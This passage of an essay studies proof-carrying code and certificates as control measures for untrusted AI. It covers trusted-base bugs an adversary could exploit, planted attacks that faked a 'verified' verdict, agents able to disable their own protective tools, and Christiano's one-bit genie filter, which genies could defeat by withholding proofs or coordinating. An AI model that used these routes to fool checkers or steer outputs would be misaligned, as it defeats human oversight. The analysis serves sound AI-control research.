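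The third case study is about the transparency of recommendations. For example, a rule might require a shop's system to rank products only by price and customer rating. A proof could then show that the list follows from the declared prices and ratings. It would not show that the ratings are honest or that the first product suits the buyer.

Necula and Lee's proofs cover every packet that could arrive, whereas a proof of φ-compliance covers one input and one output. A proof about a single case is much easier to produce, but every new answer needs a new one. It is also less necessary, because φ is decidable and the recipient could in principle compute φ(x, y) instead. For a tax bill, this may be as quick as checking the proof. The proof is more useful when φ takes a long time to evaluate, or when somebody needs a record of why an answer complied.

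Avni and colleagues regard the record as their main contribution to security. The user first has independent validators check the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user enters a *cryptographic commitment* in a public ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment fixes the query, the specification, the output, the proof, the time and the version of the validator without revealing them. Its owner opens it only for an audit.

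This layer has four claimed properties. *Binding* means the owner cannot change the contents later, and *hiding* means others cannot read them in the meantime. *Temporal ordering* establishes whether the commitment came before or after other events, and *audit correctness* concerns whether the eventual audit is reliable. Together, these properties stop the owner from later denying the decision or inventing a better justification for it.

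The ledger restores the accountability that digital signatures provide. Necula and Lee's kernel could do without it, but Avni and colleagues' proofs rule out less damage, so it is useful to know who relied on an answer and on what grounds. The ledger can discourage people and companies from acting carelessly, but it is unlikely to discourage a hostile superintelligence, which has no licence that could be revoked.

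Despite the paper's title, the scheme offers little help with most of what people would ask a superintelligence. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose and leave it to other methods to establish whether the inputs are authentic and whether the specification is correct. To make proofs easier to obtain, they suggest that regulators publish small language models trained to write proofs for the regulators' own rules.

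A model's average accuracy does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes training models to prove each answer correct in an exchange with a verifier. The verifier is sound for every input, so even a model that is right 99% of the time cannot get the verifier to accept the 1% of answers that are wrong. As with φ-compliance, someone must first formally define what counts as a correct answer.

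### Certificates for language-model pipelines

Several other proposals from 2026 attach certificates to language models' actions. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a cryptographic version of proof-carrying code. The agent submits an action with a short certificate that the action satisfies a published policy, and the verifier can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation. The certificate can also be *zero-knowledge*, meaning it reveals nothing about the private data beyond what it certifies. For instance, a bank could confirm that a customer's income is above some threshold without learning the income.

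*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) focuses on the facts used in the check. Institutions sign the relevant facts, a program applies a fixed policy to them, and a log records each decision so that outsiders can repeat it. If an action depends on a calculation, such as a drug dose, the agent has to run approved code and prove that it ran correctly. Avni and colleagues set aside whether the inputs are authentic, whereas this arrangement makes the institution that signs each fact responsible for it, although a hospital could still sign the wrong weight for a patient.

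Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proves things only about the ordinary computation around a language model, not about the model itself. One of his examples is a tool that recommends a drug and reports that the recommendation has 95% support in its documents. The recommendation relies partly on the claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug, but the drug's label contradicts that claim. A score that counts only support does not reveal this conflict. Koomullil's certificate also counts contradictions and provably blocks the answer when they exceed a limit.

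The proof assumes that a language model has correctly split the answer into claims and recognised which passages contradict them. Koomullil lists such assumptions by name, so that a user can see and reject them. In a test with contradictions inserted into questions from a public dataset, the certificate caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all. Koomullil had revised his hypotheses over earlier versions of the test, so these figures need independent confirmation.

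Koomullil's test of agents shows more clearly what a certificate does not guarantee. The agents worked with files in a closed environment, and each action needed a proof that it satisfied certain conditions. The checks blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he inserted, short of his 95% target, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. The checks blocked no legitimate deletions. The unsafe actions that got through had satisfied the conditions as he had written them, and the logs showed which conditions he would have to extend to stop them.

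*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the closest successor to Necula and Lee's kernel. Two parties sign a formal contract, and an AI agent then works inside a program called the Airlock. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, for example to make a payment or send an email, it must first prove that the action keeps to the contract whatever the tool returns. The Airlock uses the contract, a model of each tool and what the agent can see to compute the statement the agent must prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.

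In their illustration, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the proof fails because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same answer because the Airlock has recorded it. When the agent later receives a malicious email requesting the passport, the proof for sending it also fails, although the Airlock cannot recognise malice.

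The contract needs only small world models because its clauses are about records. No formula can capture whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and treat the model's rating as the truth. The agent can prove that the recorded rating is 8, but the family may still find the hotel horrible.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment, even if the agent is hostile. The proof applies to the real world only if the tools behave as their models describe and the agent can act only through those tools.

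| Proposal | What the check establishes | What people still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Avni and colleagues | the answer fits a published rule, given the inputs | the inputs are authentic and the rule is right |
| *Governing Actions, Not Agents* | the policy permits the action, given the signed facts | the institutions signed true facts |
| Koomullil | the computation around the model met its specification | the language model read the text correctly |
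| Ciliberto and colleagues | the action keeps to the contract, given the tool models | the tools match their models |

### Dickson's objection and Omohundro's reply

The main criticism of extending proofs to the physical world predates these proposals. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about systems of symbols and that nobody has a symbolic description of the world good enough to support strong guarantees. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

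Dickson then considers a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. Researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology and compares the demand for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress.

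One reader objected that Dickson had made the task harder than necessary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also mentions machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which only requires checking the ordered sequence against a list. The objection is fair, but this narrower guarantee would not cover a new virus, which is what people fear most from a superintelligence.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, since it might contain a hidden component or a manufacturing defect. This is a serious problem for proofs about machines, including an AI at the other end of an internet connection. It matters less for outputs that people receive in full. A laboratory can compute the formula from the DNA sequence it received, as Necula and Lee's kernel does with code. The problem returns when somebody has to manufacture the result.

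Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, so they do not have to verify arbitrary ones. Physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and engineers have formal models for fluids, materials and circuits. He expected verification to spread as attackers became more capable and AI made proofs easier to produce, and he reported forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026.

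The forecast about theorem proving has held up well, but Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon help with models and specifications, which is where Koomullil's agents and the self-written specifications in *SWE-PROOF* went wrong.

Designing for verification works for locks, chips and software, but not for the patient, whom nobody can redesign. Knowing the laws of physics also helps less than it seems. Another participant in the discussion argued that somebody who knew only quantum field theory could not work out in practice how water freezes under pressure. Engineers get their models largely by measurement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself notes that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply.

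When readers pressed him, Omohundro described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from attack by an AI. He wanted software without security holes, hardware that leaks no secrets, and limits on the computing power an AI can use. This goal is much more defensible than proving that an AI's actions harm nobody, and it mostly concerns things that people design.

### Which outputs fit

An output can fit the scheme for one property but not another, so it makes more sense to sort the claims people want proved than to sort the outputs.

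| Claim | What the model has to describe | Does the mapping work? |
|---|---|---|
| The program stays within its own memory | a processor | yes |
| The tax bill follows from the declared income | nothing outside the documents | yes |
| The agent commits at most €2,000 | the payment tools | yes, if the tools match their models |
| The DNA order contains no sequence on this list | nothing outside the order and the list | yes |
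| The controller keeps the power grid stable | an engineered network and its weather | partly, with margins for error and monitoring |
| The program triggers no unknown bug in anyone else's server | every server it might reach | no |
| The DNA order will harm nobody | human biology and what people do with the product | no |
| The advice is good for the person who receives it | that person's life | no |

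The mapping works when the claim is about symbols and records, or about a device built to match a description. It works partly for engineered systems whose behaviour people have measured well, provided they allow for the model's errors. It fails when the claim covers everything the output might eventually affect. This can happen even with ordinary programs, whose behaviour is exact, as the row about other people's servers shows.

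A vaccine designed by an untrusted AI would involve several of these claims at once. A proof could show that its sequence contains nothing on a list of known toxins and that the dose calculation follows the published formula. No proof available today could show that the vaccine works or that it has no delayed side effects. People would have to test it on volunteers to find out, and an AI could deliberately design a vaccine whose harmful effects appeared only after the trial had ended.

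## What the consumer still has to trust

Even for a claim that fits the scheme well, such as "this program stays within its own memory", a valid proof protects the code consumer only if the consumer's own tools work. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, and the scheme can't catch mistakes in it. The producer, its compiler and its theorem prover are outside the trusted base because checking the proof catches their mistakes.

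The trusted base of Necula and Lee's 1996 scheme has five main parts.

| Trusted part | Example of an error | What the error would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, about five pages of C | it overlooks a misapplied rule | any program, with a text that proves nothing |
| Axioms and rules | a rule of arithmetic lacks a condition | any program, with a valid proof of a false formula |
| Formula generator | it forgets the write check for one kind of store instruction | a program that uses this instruction to write anywhere |
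| Abstract machine | it misdescribes an instruction | a program that is safe on paper but not on the chip |
| Hardware | a bit in memory flips | a safe program that becomes unsafe after the check |

A small error in the axioms can make the proofs worthless. Necula and Lee's rules allow a proof to replace e₁ ⊕ e₂ ⊖ e₂ with e₁ only if e₁ fits in a 64-bit register. Without that condition, if e₁ is 2<sup>64</sup> and e₂ is 0, the first expression equals 0 because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around, so the rule would prove that 0 = 2<sup>64</sup>. This contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and the rules of logic can derive every formula from a contradiction, including permission to write to every address.

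Errors in the abstract machine can be just as small. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) uses a simplified processor whose load instruction stores an offset in 16 bits. The processor treats large values as negative, so 65,528 means −8. If the abstract machine omitted this rule, a proof could show that a program reads 65,528 places after an address when it actually reads 8 places before it.

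People can also cause hardware faults on purpose. Princeton University's history of Appel's project, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, lists a 2003 paper on attacking a virtual machine through memory errors. Dartmouth's reading list *What are Weird Machines?* includes an attack on Windows that uses RowHammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. A proof about an abstract machine can't rule out such attacks, because that machine's memory never changes by itself.

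The guarantee also depends on the kernel satisfying the precondition. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felten, 2001) shows how to reason about whether it does.

### Removing the formula generator

The 1996 checker was tiny, but the formula generator grew as the scheme expanded to cover real programming languages. In a later system for Java, the generator alone was 23,000 lines of C. Appel points out that a bug in the generator leads to the wrong formula being proved and checked. Comparing the producer's and consumer's formulas would not reveal the bug, because both sides run the same generator. Appel thought a machine-checked proof of such a generator's correctness would be daunting.

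Appel's group at Princeton removed the generator from the scheme. In their version, *foundational proof-carrying code*, the producer proves safety from the definition of the machine and the logic alone. The definition says which steps the processor can take from one state (r, m) to the next, where r is the contents of the registers and m the contents of memory. As in Necula and Lee's abstract machine, a forbidden memory access has no next state. A state is safe if the machine can never get stuck after it:

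safe-state(r, m) ≡ ∀r′ ∀m′. (r, m) →* (r′, m′) ⇒ ∃r″ ∃m″. (r′, m′) → (r″, m″)

Here ≡ means "is defined as", →* means "reaches in any number of steps", and ∃ means "there is". So safe-state(r, m) means that every state the machine can reach from (r, m) has a next state. The formula safe(p) means that program p starts in a safe state wherever the consumer loads it. That is, safe-state(r, m) is true whenever memory m contains the program and the program counter in r holds the address of its first instruction. A machine-language program is a list of numbers, so for a program of four instructions the producer might have to prove safe(8420; 2837; 2938; 2384). The consumer gets this formula by copying the numbers it received.

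In the 1996 scheme, people had proved on paper that a provable verification condition implies safety. A foundational proof has to establish safety directly. The producer can still reason backwards through the program, but it must also prove that this method is valid, and the checker examines that proof too. The producer must prove its rules about types as well. Necula's rule that a program may read both words of a pair was an axiom, but in Appel's system the producer proves it as a lemma. A producer can therefore use a new type system without asking the consumer to trust it.

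### From 36,000 lines to 2,668

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) set out to measure how small the trusted base could be. They counted lines of source code, excluding blank lines and comments.

| System | Lines in the trusted base |
|---|---|
| Various Java virtual machines | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| SpecialJ, the Java system with the 23,000-line generator | 36,000 |
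| The Princeton checker | 2,668 |

The Princeton total is 803 lines of C and 1,865 lines of axioms and definitions. The C code uses no library functions, because an adversary might exploit a bug in one. Its largest part is a 428-line parser, which lets people write the axioms and definitions in readable notation. Without the parser, people would have to inspect 22,270 entries in a data structure, which Appel and colleagues considered impossible.

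Of the 1,865 lines, 1,465 describe the Sparc processor. This description makes up more than half of what the consumer has to trust, and a better checker would not correct a mistake in it. Appel and colleagues suggest testing the description by turning it into a simulator and comparing the simulator with a real Sparc.

By one estimate, the first web browsers with Java had one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ's trusted base would contain about twelve such bugs and the Princeton checker's about one. This is a rough guide, since people write a proof checker more carefully than a browser. The comparison also favours Princeton, because SpecialJ handled Java programs, while the Princeton checker had been tried on a collection of lemmas for later use in proofs about programs.

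The smaller trusted base made the producer's work much harder. By 2001, the group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and had been stuck for more than a year on how to describe data that a program can change. The project did not have all its parts until 2005. A smaller trusted base looks more worthwhile now that language models can write long proofs cheaply, since an error in that base is as dangerous as ever.

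### An error that occurs once in a billion

Appel and colleagues argue that rare bugs matter more in computer security than in mathematics, because an adversary can study the proof checker and the compiler, find a bug and design a proof to trigger it. People who use proof checkers for mathematics have reason not to worry much about such bugs. The paper quotes a researcher who thought it unlikely that a fault in a compiler, for example, would make a checker accept a false proof.

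Suppose a bug makes a checker accept one invalid proof in a billion. A careless producer submits 1,000 invalid proofs a day, none of them designed to exploit the bug. On average, the checker will accept one about every 2,700 years.

Suppose a bug makes the checker accept one in a billion invalid proofs. An adversary with its own copy of the checker can privately test a million invalid proofs a second, so even random attempts will produce one that passes in about 17 minutes on average. If the adversary reads the checker's code and understands the bug, it may need only one attempt. The consumer receives only the proof that passes and sees no failed attempts that might arouse suspicion.

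The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the careless producer's proofs as much as on the checker. A strategic producer can fool the checker if there is an invalid proof that passes and the producer can find it. A long record of reliable use is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe against such a producer. Appel and colleagues had used another checker, Twelf, for years and had never seen it accept an invalid proof, but they had not tested it as an adversary would.

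The adversary can also look for weaknesses in the rest of the trusted base. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) reviews attacks through the policy, the memory model, the abstraction of the machine and the formal system. A *weird machine* is a computation that a system can perform but its designers never intended. In proof-carrying code, one can arise when the proof does not capture and forbid everything an untrusted program might do. Vanegue calls the result a "shadow execution". This can happen even if the checker has no bugs, because a proof can be valid for an incomplete description of the system.

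### Several checkers

The consumer can run two checkers written by different people and accept a proof only if both accept it. As with Christiano's arbiters, this helps only if the checkers have different flaws. If one checker mishandles very large numbers and the other confuses variable names, there may be no single proof that exploits both bugs.

The checkers also need compilers, which may contain bugs. Worse, an adversary might have written the compiler to plant a flaw in the checker. Appel and colleagues suggest compiling the checker with several different compilers and running each compiled version on the same proof. Alternatively, someone could read the compiled checker, which is about 3,900 machine instructions. They call this tedious but not out of the question, though it would be hopeless for a Java virtual machine.

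A second checker protects against errors only in the parts it does not share with the first. About two-thirds of the Princeton trusted base consists of axioms and definitions, and the group had no independent version of those.

### Checkers that nobody read

A consumer can ask for a proof that the checker is correct. Appel and colleagues saw limited value in this for their own checker, because the tool that checked the proof would have a larger trusted base than the checker itself. The case for such a proof is stronger when the checker is too long for anyone to read carefully. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write such checkers and prove them correct.

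Philipp starts with a weakness in tools such as Verus, which many experiments with AI-written proofs rely on. Verus turns a program and its specification into logical queries and sends them to a *solver* called z3, which looks for a case in which the program breaks its specification. If the solver finds one, anyone can check that case. If it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such case exists, Verus accepts that answer on trust. Earlier researchers had found dozens of bugs that made solvers give wrong answers, most of them in z3. Philipp also cites earlier projects in which AI systems passed a verifier without proving what it required.

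In his system, a solver must supply a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer. Take four conditions on two statements, x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment of true or false to x and y satisfies all four conditions, and the certificate proves this in two steps. The first step derives that x is true from conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true, and condition 2 would then fail. The second step derives a contradiction from conditions 3 and 4, because when x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true, and condition 4 then fails. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search.

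The agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every specification, proof and line of code. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. After the human's review, software prevented the agents from changing a specification, and a separate agent repeated every test from a clean start. Most kinds of certificate have two checkers. Agents proved the first correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, whose small kernel checks every step. Other agents wrote the second, faster checker in Rust and proved it correct with Verus.

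The proofs of the fast checkers still depended on z3, because Verus did. Philipp therefore required a certificate for every answer z3 gave while Verus was verifying the checkers. A checker proved correct in Isabelle, without Verus, also had to accept each certificate, because relying on the fast checkers alone would have been circular.

### Results and planted attacks

The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers from 20 Rust packages, in about the time Verus took to verify the packages. Three of the packages were the fast checkers themselves, and the other 17 were small examples from Philipp's own project. The result therefore shows that the method works on the code it was built for, but not how often it would work on other people's programs.

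Philipp also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. For instance, the checker drat-trim treated numbers with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it read −010 as −8. It therefore accepted a one-line proof that a formula had no solution when it did have one. Solvers have little reason to write leading zeros, so this bug might never matter by accident, but an adversary can add them deliberately.

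One solver, Sundance, produced a valid proof about the wrong problem. It ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, then proved that the withdrawn and current assumptions contradicted each other. Philipp's verified checker accepted this proof when given Sundance's version of the problem. His checkers for z3's certificates avoid this mistake as Necula and Lee's kernel does, by deriving from the original input what the certificate must prove.

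To test the whole system, Philipp planted defects that its checks should have caught. The system rejected all 44 false certificates and faulty translations. Of 17 attacks on the surrounding tools, such as changes to a protected specification or tests that tested nothing, 14 succeeded. The most serious changed the code that prints the verdict, so that it could print "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected. After repairs, all 17 attacks failed, but Philipp had designed the repairs for these particular attacks.

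The experiment tested a fixed list of defects rather than an adversary that finds its own attacks. Philipp had first tried to have AI agents attack the system freely, but the models' safety guardrails blocked or stopped the work. He had in mind an agent that tries to get a passing verdict without any plan for what happens afterwards.

In his account, one specification failed four of its six independent reviews, although the agents' own validator reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, a reviewing agent wrote a symbol that two trusted programs read differently, and the system certified a false claim. These results are good evidence for independent review, but they also show that a flaw can survive several rounds.

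### What remains

Philipp lists what his system still trusts and gives the size of most of it.

| Trusted code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 |
| The same specifications rewritten for Verus | 2,538 |
| Input readers and other supporting code for the Isabelle checkers | 5,649 |
| Input reader for one of the fast checkers | 1,659 |
| Input and output code for the fast checkers, including the code that prints verdicts | 1,150 |
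| Tools that protect the specifications and the tests | 1,357 |

The total of about 14,900 lines is more than five times that of the Princeton trusted base, though the system handles many more kinds of proof. The total excludes Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the hardware and the part of Verus that translates Rust programs. Philipp knows of three bugs in that part of Verus that let it verify false statements, which is one reason for the second checker.

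Of the lines in the table, people review only the specifications, which are about 5,100 lines. The agents wrote roughly 130,000 lines of proofs and verified code. No human has read the input readers, one of which has no second version to compare it with. When a reviewer deliberately introduced errors into that reader that could have led the system to accept false claims, it still passed the agents' own tests.

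All the agents used models from one family, so they may share blind spots. These do little harm in proofs, because Isabelle's kernel checks each proof without relying on the models, but the specifications and input readers have no comparable protection. The protective tools run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Philipp leaves moving them out of the agents' reach to future work.

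This is a serious weakness if the agents are strategic, but it does not rule out using a checker written by an untrusted AI. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to keep AI away from the proof checker altogether, but Philipp's results suggest that an untrusted AI could write a long, fast checker if a kernel that people wrote and understand accepts a proof that the checker is correct. People would still have to read the specification in that proof and run the check on a machine that the AI cannot alter.

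## The producer's choice among outputs that all pass the check

If the consumer's checker, axioms and hardware are all perfect, every output that passes obeys the policy. A strategic producer can still choose which acceptable output to send, and most policies allow a great many.

Both of Necula and Lee's policies leave this choice almost completely open because they require nothing of the result. A packet filter returns its verdict on each packet in register r0, and it may accept every packet, none, or only those with an odd number of bytes. The table program may write any 64-bit number in the data word as long as the tag is not zero.

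### Who relies on the result

The producer's freedom to choose among filters that pass the check did little harm in 1996 because the producer also used the result. The kernel runs the filter, but the packets go to the application that supplied it, so an application with a bad filter misses its own packets. The main exception is privacy, since a filter that accepts everything shows its application other people's traffic. To prevent this, the kernel's owner would need a separate rule about who may install filters.

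The table program is a less clear case. Necula and Lee suggest that the table's entries might represent capabilities such as file descriptors, the numbers a process uses to refer to its open files. Elsewhere in the paper, they give incrementing a file descriptor as an example of something a stricter policy could forbid. Their sample program adds 1 to the data word. If the kernel later treated that word as a permission, its owner would care which number was in it, and the published policy would be too weak.

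A person who asks an oracle for something, such as a treatment or a program, will also use the answer. Buyers of add-on modules for Quark XPress were in a similar position, because a module that stays within its own memory can still print the wrong prices. Ordinary suppliers have a reason to send something useful because they want to be paid again, but a hostile superintelligence may have no such reason.

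### Average harm and worst-case harm

Suppose the consumer would accept any of N outputs for a given question. By choosing one of them, the producer controls up to log<sub>2</sub> N bits of what the consumer receives. For the table's data word, N is 2<sup>64</sup>, so the producer controls 64 bits. Some of this freedom is easy to overlook. If a proof contains ten lemmas that do not depend on one another, the producer can arrange them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which gives it almost 22 bits.

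Let h(y) be the harm that results when somebody uses the output y. A producer that is indifferent to harm and picks among the acceptable outputs at random does, on average,

(1/N) × Σ h(y), summed over all y in A.

A producer that wants to do harm, and can tell which outputs are harmful, does max h(y).

Suppose that one in a million of the outputs the checker accepts would kill a million people, and the rest would kill nobody. The indifferent producer causes an average of one death per question, but the chance that it sends a harmful output even once in a thousand questions is about 0.1%. The adversary sends a harmful output on the first question and kills a million people.

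Picking out one output in a million takes about 20 bits, because log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000 is 19.9. A producer restricted to fewer bits may have no harmful output to choose from. In the table, the producer receives 2<sup>b</sup> randomly drawn acceptable outputs and may send any one of them. The chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>2<sup>b</sup></sup>.

| Bits of choice (b) | Outputs to choose from | Chance that at least one is harmful |
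|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 65% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | practically 100% |

A consumer who has no idea which outputs are harmful can therefore still gain a lot by reducing the producer's choice.

### A filter that reports one bit

Christiano tried to remove the choice in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which he posted in December 2010 as the follow-up to his cryptographic box. He imagines a genie in a bottle that is far more intelligent than all human scientists together and wants to destroy civilisation. Its messages pass through a filter that can do anything the owner likes with them. The owner can either destroy the genie or free it into another world, from which it can't affect this one. The genie wants to be freed rather than destroyed more than it wants anything else. The owner can conjure up as many genies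 as necessary and uses a new one for each question.

The questions are problems whose solutions a machine can check, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano rejects the obvious plan of letting valid solutions through and blocking everything else, because a valid proof could also contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. The commenter jimrandomh, who defended the scheme, described the danger as correct information with its "degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

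In Christiano's scheme, the genie gives its solution to the filter, and the filter tells the owner only whether it received a valid one. The timing of the report could also carry information. If the genie could choose the second within a ten-minute period when the report arrives, it would control about 9 extra bits. The filter therefore accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports at the end of that period.

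Knowing whether a solution exists is almost as useful as having it. The owner asks one genie for a 1-bit proof, the next for a 2-bit proof, and so on until a genie succeeds at some length L. The owner then asks for a proof of length L that begins with 0. If the filter reports success, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it must be 1. Each further question settles one more bit. The owner ends up with the shortest proof the genies could find, and the alphabetically first of that length.

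This takes about two questions per bit, or 20 million for a proof of 10 million bits, which is still far quicker than searching without the genies. The owner could extract a 100-bit proof with about 200 questions, while a search might have to try all of the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> strings of that length.

### Eight questions for four bits

Suppose the only valid proofs of four bits or fewer are 0110, which is harmless, and 1100, which contains a harmful message. Real proofs and messages are much longer, but the steps are the same. The third column shows what happens if the fifth genie finds the harmless proof and withholds it.

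| Genie | If every genie is honest | If genie 5 keeps its proof back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | length 1? no | length 1? no |
| 2 | length 2? no | length 2? no |
| 3 | length 3? no | length 3? no |
| 4 | length 4? yes | length 4? yes |
| 5 | begins with 0? yes | begins with 0? no |
| 6 | begins with 00? no | begins with 10? no |
| 7 | begins with 010? no | begins with 110? yes |
| 8 | is it 0110? yes | is it 1100? yes |
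| Result | 0110 | 1100 |

A "yes" doesn't require trusting the AI, because the filter has checked a valid proof, but a "no" could mean either that no proof exists or that the AI withheld one. The commenter apophenia pointed out that, because the filter can't distinguish these cases, the AI can choose some of the output bits.

Together, genies that are willing to withhold proofs can use their one-bit answers to steer the owner to any valid proof they like, of any length. They answer "no" to every shorter length and to every 0 where their chosen proof has a 1, and they can support every "yes" they need with the chosen proof itself. Limiting each genie to one bit therefore does not limit the genies as a group. The scheme works only if each genie has a decisive reason to be honest.

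### Isolating one solution at random

Christiano also describes a faster version, which would extract a trillion-bit proof in about 80 questions. About 40 of them are used to find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, since a trillion is about 2<sup>40</sup>. The rest use an idea from Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, who showed how to reduce a large set of solutions to a single one without knowing any of them.

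The owner adds random constraints unrelated to the problem. To make one, the owner tosses a coin for each bit position to decide whether to include it. Another toss decides whether the number of 1s in the included positions must be even or odd. Each solution meets such a constraint with probability 1/2, so with N solutions and k constraints, about N/2<sup>k</sup> solutions remain. For example, 20 constraints would reduce a million solutions to about one.

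For a suitable k, the chance of leaving exactly one solution is at least 3/16. A given solution survives with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup>. Any two different solutions pass or fail independently, so both survive with probability 1/4<sup>k</sup>. A given solution therefore survives alone with probability at least (1/2<sup>k</sup>)(1 − x), where x = N/2<sup>k</sup>. Adding this up over all N solutions shows that exactly one survives with probability at least x(1 − x). Some value of k always puts x between 1/4 and 1/2, where x(1 − x) is at least 3/16. The owner can repeat the process with new constraints until it works.

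The owner doesn't know N, so finding the right k takes a second search of about 40 questions. The last genie then provides a complete proof, which passes the filter. Letting the proof through is safe only if no other message could have passed.

This method selects a random solution, so the owner faces the average harm. The slower method selects the shortest solution, which could be more or less harmful than average. It could be more harmful if, for instance, the easiest way to satisfy a careless specification is to exploit a gap in it. Neither method helps if typical solutions are dangerous. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity.

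The faster version also makes dishonesty more rewarding. Suppose there are a million solutions and the owner asks for one that meets ten constraints. About a thousand qualify, but the genie withholds them all. The owner concludes that ten constraints are too many and settles on nine, which leaves about 2,000 solutions. The last genie can choose freely among these, so one lie gains the genies about 11 bits.

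### Why a genie might be honest

Christiano argues that the genies will be honest. A genie can't make the filter report success without a valid proof, so it can lie only by withholding a proof it has found. If it does, the owner will destroy it instead of freeing it. Since the genie cares more about its freedom than about harming people, it will hand over the proof, and every other genie will reason the same way.

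A real AI would need goals with this structure. Christiano suggests an AI that tries to get a reward button pressed before a punishment button, which he thought would be much easier to build than a friendly AI. It has to care about which button is pressed first. If it cared about the number of presses, it might accept punishment now and help a later AI escape, trusting that AI to press its reward button many times.

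Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, called the scheme security by obscurity. He argued that if fear of discovery keeps a genie honest, the owner could ask for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano replied that he was hiding nothing from the genie. The owner would have to recognise lies told in plain English in order to punish them, whereas in Christiano's scheme a genie that claims to have a proof must show it to the filter.

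That reply is convincing, but the assumption about goals is demanding. DanArmak argued that a self-improving AI would have to keep its goal through every change, and that this might be the hardest part of building a friendly AI. Christiano thought a goal as simple as pressing a button would be easier to keep.

A later essay, *Why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards*, considers a similar AI that cares only whether its reward is 1 or 0. Such an AI gains nothing from an enormous reward, but it will still seize control of the reward if that makes a 1 more likely than behaving well does. In Christiano's scheme, most genies can't earn a reward by behaving well. In the honest run above, the owner destroys five of the eight genies because the proofs they were asked for don't exist. These five lose nothing by trying to seize the button, so they would try even if the chance of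 success were small.

When the commenter Jack brought up genies that have no solution, Christiano answered that such a genie has "literally no agency", because nothing it can say will make the filter report success. He is right about the filter, but his answer requires the rest of the box to be perfect, because these genies have a strong incentive to attack it.

### Would separate genies act together?

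Yudkowsky objected that the genies could cooperate without communicating. He relied on *timeless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Each genie could predict the others, identify the most obvious joint plan and carry out its part. They wouldn't need similar goals as long as each did better by coordinating than by not doing so.

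A commenter called jsteinhardt suggested that the plan might be for all the genies to aim for "the lexicographically first proof that contains some pernicious message to humanity" and answer "no" whenever an earlier proof would get in the way. In the small case, that proof is 1100.

According to jimrandomh, the genies could not coordinate if their preferences were as Christiano described. Each genie wants first to avoid punishment and only then to destroy the world. It therefore prefers all genies being honest to all of them lying, and the others can offer nothing that makes up for its own destruction. Christiano added that he would happily let the genies talk to one another. He asked why an AI that wants paperclips should give up ten of them so that an AI with different goals could save ten lives.

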